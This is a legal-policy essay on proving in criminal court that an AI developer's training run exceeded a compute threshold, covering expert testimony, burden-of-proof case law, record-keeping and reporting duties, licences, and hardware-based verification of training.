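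Defence counsel will mention that the European Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent. Taking 30 per cent off 1.18 × 10^26 leaves 8.3 × 10^25. The prosecution can reply that the Commission allows this margin because providers may have trouble getting precise figures, for example when they estimate before training has finished, whereas its expert worked from step times after training. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so a laboratory that sells its model in Europe may have a document that contradicts its witness.

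### Who can testify

Few people have worked on a training run of this size, and almost all of them have worked for a possible defendant or one of its rivals. Opposing counsel will question an expert without that experience about the gap. Rule 702 accepts knowledge, training and education as well as experience, so the judge would seldom exclude her for that alone. The arithmetic is the same for a large run as for a small one, though judgements about breakdowns and idle time do change with scale. The prosecutor could call an academic to explain the operation count and a cluster engineer to explain the interruptions. The expert could also take a blind test before trial, calculating the compute used in several finished runs from records with the totals removed.

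Every obvious source of experts has a conflict that the other side can use:

- Former employees of the defendant know its systems best, but may hold its shares or resent having left. A confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse them from a subpoena.
- A rival's engineers have the experience, but their employer would gain from a conviction, and the judge would probably not let them see the logs.
- Nvidia and the cloud companies understand the hardware, but sell to the laboratories and have invested in several of them.
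- Epoch AI's staff have published the most on estimating compute. OpenAI funded the organisation's FrontierMath benchmark, which either side could raise in a case against OpenAI or a competitor.
- University researchers may depend on grants or free computing from the industry.
- Staff at the government's national laboratories run very large computers, though the defence would remind jurors who pays them.

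Erben and colleagues acknowledge that much of their published guidance draws general lessons from limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. Experts are routinely paid and jurors expect it, so payment hurts an expert's credibility less than evidence that the expert started from the conclusion. Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that in a Texas trial over a factory explosion, an expert for the manufacturer 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, which included a request to show that the company was "0% at fault". The jury assigned 3M 30 per cent of the fault.

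A judge who distrusts both sides' witnesses can appoint an expert under Rule 706. She would report to both sides, either could call and cross-examine her, and in a criminal case she would be paid from public funds. Letting one neutral person examine the most sensitive files might ease the trade-secret dispute. But federal judges rarely appoint experts, and here they would have to choose from the same small group with the same connections. Jurors might also defer to her if they learned that the judge had picked her, so a mistake in her allowance for downtime could decide the case. The judge could ask her a narrower question, such as whether the government's calculation matches the logs, and leave the competing totals to the parties' experts.

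An English judge can simplify the dispute by directing the two sides' experts to meet before trial and list what they agree on. Each expert owes a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the side that pays. For the laboratory with 48,000 chips, the experts would probably agree on the chip count, the step times and the formula, leaving the jury to decide only what the cluster did during the missing 19 days. American lawyers can reach the same result by stipulation, a formal agreement that a fact is true, but a criminal defendant has no duty to make one.

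## Writing the law so that the threshold can be proved

American constitutional law does not allow a statute to simply make the developer prove that its model stayed below the threshold, but it leaves room for some narrower versions of that rule. Shifting the burden of proof would be the simplest way to help a prosecutor. The developer planned the run, paid for the chips and wrote the logs, so it should find the question easier to answer than anyone else would.

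### Making the developer disprove the number

A presumption requires or allows a court to treat one fact as proved once the prosecutor has proved another. Suppose a statute required jurors to presume that a developer had passed 10^26 operations if it ran a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second for 30 days and then released a model. The cluster would have crossed the threshold only if it averaged at least 39 per cent of its peak speed, which some training runs do and others don't.

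The U.S. Supreme Court rejected presumptions of this kind in two murder cases about intent. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the trial judge had told jurors that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The Court noted that nobody had told them they had a choice. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), a Georgia case, an escaped prisoner had shot a man through a front door and claimed that the gun went off when the victim slammed it. The judge told jurors to presume intent but added that the defendant could rebut the presumption. The Court rejected this instruction too, because jurors would still have to find intent unless the defendant persuaded them otherwise. The compute presumption would fail for the same reason, however freely the statute let a developer rebut it with its logs.

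A permissive inference is safer because it only tells jurors what they may conclude. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld one in *Ulster County Court v. Allen* (1979), where police had found two large handguns in an open handbag in a car with four occupants. New York law allowed jurors to infer that everyone in the car possessed the guns. Such an inference is valid if it is rational on the facts of the case. If other evidence supports the inference, it need only meet the Court's test in *Leary v. United States* (1969), which requires that the inferred fact more likely than not follow from the proved one.

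The laboratory that rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days would have needed 65 per cent utilisation to reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so an inference from the rental alone would fail that test. With 60,000 chips it would have needed 22 per cent, and the inference would be reasonable if all the chips were training one model. But jurors could draw that inference without a statute, so a statute would help the prosecutor little.

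### The argument from better knowledge

In *Tot v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that a presumption could rest on how much more easily the defendant could produce the evidence. Federal law barred people convicted of violent crimes from receiving guns shipped between states, and treated their possession of a gun as presumptive evidence that they had received it that way. Police found Tot with a pistol in Newark, and he said he had bought it years before the law existed. The Court agreed that he knew better than anyone how he got it, but held that this could not justify the presumption "standing alone". Defendants usually know more than prosecutors about what they did, so the government's argument would allow a legislature to presume every element of every crime. The proved fact must first have a rational connection to the presumed one.

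Justice Cardozo had accepted a broader version of the argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. California* (1934). A racist California law barred most Japanese immigrants from using farmland, and an accused tenant had to prove that he was a citizen or could become one. Cardozo wrote that a state may shift the burden of proof to the defendant if the facts it has already proved call for an explanation, or if the defendant can obtain the proof far more easily and the shift would cause him no hardship. One of his examples was a general ban with exceptions, such as a rule against practising a trade without a licence.

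The Court nevertheless reversed both convictions in *Morrison*. Using farmland suggested no crime, and nothing showed that the landlord knew more about his tenant's origins than the state did. Training a model suggests no crime either, and a start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model may, like the landlord, know no more than the prosecutor about the compute used to train the original.

### Whether "below the threshold" could be a defence

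An affirmative defence is one that the defendant must raise, and often prove. In *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine rule that treated an intentional killing as malicious unless the defendant proved that he had acted in the heat of passion. Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York*, it upheld a similar law that let a defendant reduce murder to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. The main difference was that New York, unlike Maine, did not include malice in its definition of murder.

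The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. United States* (2013), which sets the current rule, bars the law from making defendants prove a defence that negates an element of the crime. Calvin Smith had spent the last six years of an alleged drug conspiracy in prison, and said he had withdrawn from it too long ago for the government to prosecute him. The Court required him to prove his withdrawal, because withdrawing from a conspiracy doesn't contradict having joined it. It added that Smith knew best what steps he had taken to leave, while the government could hardly prove that he had taken none.

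If the crime is to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without approval, a developer that claims it stayed below that number is denying an element of the crime, and the prosecutor must disprove the claim. A legislature could instead make it a crime to train with more than 10^25 operations without approval, with a defence for developers that prove their total was no more than 10^26. That is probably valid under *Patterson*, because the prosecutor would still have to prove every element of the crime, including that the developer used more than 10^25 operations.

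Under this wording, a laboratory that used 4 × 10^25 operations and lawfully deleted its logs could be convicted because it couldn't prove how much compute it had used. A small firm could often prove the defence from its invoices, since 5,000 H100s running for 60 days cannot exceed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. A large company's invoices cover many models, so they wouldn't show how much compute went into one of them. The defence would therefore be fair only if the same law had required every developer above 10^25 operations to keep its logs.

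States can also protect defendants more than the federal constitution does. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Conspiracy* (2013), Wisconsin requires the prosecution to disprove affirmative defences even where due process would let the state put the burden on the defendant.

English judges ask whether a reverse burden is a proportionate limit on the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with a bag of cocaine said he hadn't known what was in it. Most of the Law Lords thought that a statute requiring him to "prove" his ignorance should be read as requiring only some evidence of it, after which the prosecution would have to disprove it. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the Law Lords upheld a law requiring a drunk man in charge of a car to prove that he was unlikely to drive it. The offence targeted a real danger,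 and whether he would have driven depended largely on his own intentions. A developer's compute total, like Sheldrake's intentions, is known mainly to the accused, but it is also a physical quantity that investigators can reconstruct. An English court would also weigh the possible prison sentence.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose systemic risk, though the provider may rebut this. The presumption is a limited model for criminal law because it doesn't help prove how much compute was used. The European Commission must still establish that if the provider disputes it. No criminal court applies the presumption, since the Act imposes administrative fines.

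American civil law gives legislatures similar freedom. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Company* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld presumptions that helped coal miners with lung disease claim compensation, because there was a rational connection between the miners' work and their illness. A statute could therefore presume the amount of compute used from chip-hours in a civil penalty case.

### What a legislature could make provable instead

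The other options change what the prosecutor has to prove.

| Option | What the prosecutor must prove | Who bears the burden | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record duty from 10^25 | The run passed 10^25 and the records are missing | Developers of large models | A guilty developer accepts the lighter charge |
| Signed compute statement | One entry is false and the signer knew it | Developers of large models | The developer files nothing |
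| Reports by providers and data centres | The company failed to report | Cloud companies and data-centre owners | The reports show capacity, not one model's total |
| Limit on cluster capacity | The number and speed of the chips | Anyone with a large cluster, including those who only serve users | The developer uses several smaller clusters |
| Limit on spending | The cost of the run | Developers that pay high prices | The price of chips a company owns is disputable |
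| Licence | The regulated activity and the lack of a licence | Every applicant, and the licensing agency | The licence needs a trigger of its own |
| Crime only for defying an order | The order, notice of it and wilful defiance | Developers that receive an order | The order comes too late |

If a duty to keep records starts at a tenth of the main threshold, prosecutors must still prove that a run crossed that lower threshold, but this is much easier to prove. An expert estimated that the laboratory with two rented clusters used 1.08 × 10^26 operations. If her estimate has a factor-of-3 range, the probability that the run exceeded 10^26 is about 55 per cent, but the probability that it exceeded 10^25 is more than 99.9 per cent. A prosecutor who could not prove the main offence could still get the laboratory convicted of keeping no records.

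The statute should name the specific records it requires, because "compute records" could mean a single figure in a spreadsheet. An expert would need the step logs, the token counts from reinforcement learning and data generation, the number format, the chip-hours, dated checkpoints and a table linking project names to released models. The statute should also list which activities count towards the total, so that the records use the same categories.

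In federal tax law, wilfully failing to keep required records is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison, while evasion carries up to five. A taxpayer whose records would prove evasion may therefore be better off keeping none. A compute law could avoid this by punishing a developer that wilfully keeps no logs as severely as one that wilfully crosses the threshold, and imposing only civil fines for careless gaps.

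Developers could also send the regulator a hash of each month's logs. The hash reveals nothing about the model, but the regulator could use it to detect whether a manager had rewritten the logs after an investigation began. This check would miss any log that was falsified before it was hashed.

A law could require every developer that uses more than 10^25 operations in training to file the total, signed by a senior officer. Lying to federal officials about something material is already a crime, so Congress might only need to require the filing.

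A form that asked only for the total would be little help to a prosecutor. To show that a stated total of 9.0 × 10^25 was a lie, she would have to prove that the true total was substantially higher. If the form also asked for the number of chips, their dates of use, the token count and the active parameters, she could instead prove that one of those entries was false. For example, a statement listing 20,000 chips would be false if the cloud companies had billed for 40,000 on the same run, whatever the utilisation.

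The form's wording matters because, under *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. A lawyer asked a bankrupt film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. He had also had a personal account, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. If a form asked whether "the training run" had exceeded 10^26, a developer could answer for pre-training alone. The form should also let developers give a range and explain it, since an honest estimate can turn out wrong.

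### Reports from cloud providers and data centres

The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 would have made the owner of any data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second report its location and the owner's name. It would also have required chip sellers and cloud providers to collect and keep records of their foreign customers' names, internet addresses, locations and beneficial owners.

The data-centre threshold has the same gap as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The laboratory that rented 48,000 H100s would have stayed below the threshold, because even in 8-bit arithmetic those chips together perform 9.5 × 10^19 operations per second. The customer checks would not have covered the laboratory either, because it was American.

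Heim and colleagues would extend record keeping to domestic customers that use compute on the scale of the largest training runs. A customer could declare what it was using the chips for, and the provider would compare the declaration with the use it could observe. The rule would also apply to companies that supply their own computing, since Google or Meta could otherwise avoid it by not counting as customers.

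A provider can measure chip-hours well, but it is worse at identifying what a customer was running. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a false report to a regulator, and that real customers' jobs vary more than those in a study. A provider's classification should therefore prompt questions but should not be used as proof of an offence.

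Compute providers would give courts better evidence if the law required them to count the operations their chips perform and keep the counts under seal for several years. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which regulators see high-level usage on request and detailed records stay confidential unless they are needed for enforcement or a court case.

### Thresholds that are easier to measure

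A legislature could also set the threshold on a cluster's speed instead of on training compute. If it were a crime to run an unregistered cluster above 10^20 operations per second, the prosecutor would only have to count the chips and multiply by their published speed. But this rule would also cover clusters used only to answer users' questions, and a developer could stay below the limit by training for longer or on several smaller clusters.

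A spending limit lets the prosecutor rely on invoices and bank records, and works best against laboratories that rent their chips. For a company that owns its chips, the cost of a run depends on how quickly the accountants write them off. The AI Kill Switch Act's test uses current market prices, which avoids disputes about write-offs but allows disputes about what the market price was.

A less familiar option is to count the operations that the chips assigned to a run could have performed, using a speed for each chip that the regulator publishes in advance. The prosecutor would no longer have to prove utilisation or the number format. The limit would have to be higher, because at 35 per cent utilisation a run of 10^26 operations uses about 2.9 × 10^26 operations of capacity. A developer with inefficient software would reach the limit after fewer actual operations, so the limit would correspond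 less closely to any danger the model poses.

This definition doesn't help with shared clusters. The 48,000 chips had a capacity of 3.28 × 10^26 operations over 80 days. If another team used them for 19 of those days, the run's share falls to 2.5 × 10^26, which is below the limit. The case therefore still depends on how the chips were used during that time.

### Licences and orders

A licence requirement changes the question from how much the developer computed to whether it had permission. The agency's register shows whether a licence exists, and a developer that has one can easily produce it. *Morrison* cites many cases in which American courts made defendants produce a licence for a business that would otherwise be illegal. In England, *R v Edwards* (1975) required a man accused of selling alcohol without a licence to prove that he had one.

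A legislature could make it a crime to train a model without a licence, but it would be unlikely to require a licence for every model, since that would cover models students train for homework. If the law required a licence only above 10^26 operations, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the training run exceeded that number. The licence requirement should therefore depend on something the prosecutor can prove from outside the company, such as renting or owning more than a certain number of advanced chips. The licence would then be a permit to hold computing power, and the licensing agency would have to process applications from hospitals and weather services as well as AI laboratories.

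Another approach is to settle the amount of compute in civil proceedings and use the criminal law only against a developer that disobeys the resulting order. The regulator could demand the logs, apply a civil presumption about compute if they were missing, and order the developer to stop or to preserve its records. A prosecutor would then prove that the developer received the order and wilfully disobeyed it. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this form, though without the presumption.

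As with that bill, a person could go to prison over a compute figure settled on a lower standard of proof. Supporters would reply that the crime is defying the order, as in contempt of court, and that the developer could have contested the figure first. That reply works only if the developer had a real chance to contest it. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the government charged two men with re-entering the country after deportation, but their deportation hearing had been so flawed that they lost their chance of judicial review. The Supreme Court held that the government could not use the deportation orders to prove the crime. A compute order that took effect before any judge could review it would be open to the same challenge.

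Orders can also come too late, because a regulator has to know about a run to forbid it, and a developer that keeps its run secret may release the model before any order is issued. An order therefore works best together with the record and provider duties that would reveal the run.

### Chips that keep their own records

Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to make the hardware supply the evidence in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. His scheme has three parts:

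- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory.
- The developer keeps a training transcript, with the data, settings and checkpoints that produced those weights.
- Governments track sales of advanced chips, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster in secret.

An inspector would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each one. She would then re-run short stretches of the training to check that training from one checkpoint on the stated data produces the next. The sample could be small. If a hidden run occupied 5 per cent of a company's chips and left a fingerprint on each, a random sample of 90 would include at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time.

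A prosecutor could multiply the verified training steps by the operations in each step to get a minimum for the compute used, which wouldn't depend on average utilisation or anyone's memory. A developer that left the last month of training out of its transcript would have to explain why its chips held fingerprints of weights that the transcript doesn't contain. The inspector would also have to confirm that the first checkpoint was random, because a developer could otherwise start the transcript from a half-trained model and leave out half the compute.

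A defence lawyer would find gaps in the scheme. Chips running the same step twice can give slightly different results, so the inspector has to accept small mismatches, and researchers have shown that forgers can exploit that tolerance in earlier methods of proving that training took place. The inspector can also learn little from fingerprints about discarded synthetic data, which never entered the model's weights. Chips that laboratories already own would need new firmware that their owners couldn't remove.

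Since then, researchers have done more to widen the range of methods than to produce a working system. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification for international agreements, from security features in chips and separate monitoring devices to interviews and whistleblower programmes, and listed the research each still needed. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already produce a signed report of the firmware and security settings they are running, but that report doesn't count a model's training operations. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, covers the location of exported chips, not what they compute. Power readings would be a cheap alternative, but the 2026 finding showed that they constrain estimates of compute only weakly.

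As of December 2026, no government is known to require chips to record training in the way Shavit proposed. A legislature could fund development of the method now and later make such records a condition of a licence, but a criminal law that depended on them today could not be enforced.

### Cost, secrecy and thresholds that age

The cost to small developers depends almost entirely on the amount of compute at which the duty to keep records starts. At 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, 10^25 operations take about 8 million H100-hours and cost $16 million. A developer that spends that much on a run can afford to store its logs. If the duty started at 10^23, it would cover runs costing about $160,000, including many university projects, but would do little more to help prove that a developer crossed the threshold.

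Developers will object that competitors and foreign governments would want to steal a file describing how they built their best model. To limit that risk, the law can leave the logs with the developer, send the regulator only the hashes and the signed statement, and require a subpoena or warrant for the rest. Cloud providers worry that customers will move to countries that require less disclosure, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme needs other governments to join it.

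The threshold will also become outdated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, three years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match its performance with about 6 × 10^24. A fixed threshold would miss that developer, and it would also catch more ordinary firms as chips became cheaper.

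S. 5616 would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to its definition at least every two years, but only Congress could have made them. Congress could instead let the Commerce Department change the threshold. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, with criminal penalties for making or selling them, because Congress had set specific limits on that power. A new threshold should apply only to training runs that begin after it is published. Otherwise, a developer could commit a crime by finishing a run that was lawful when it began.
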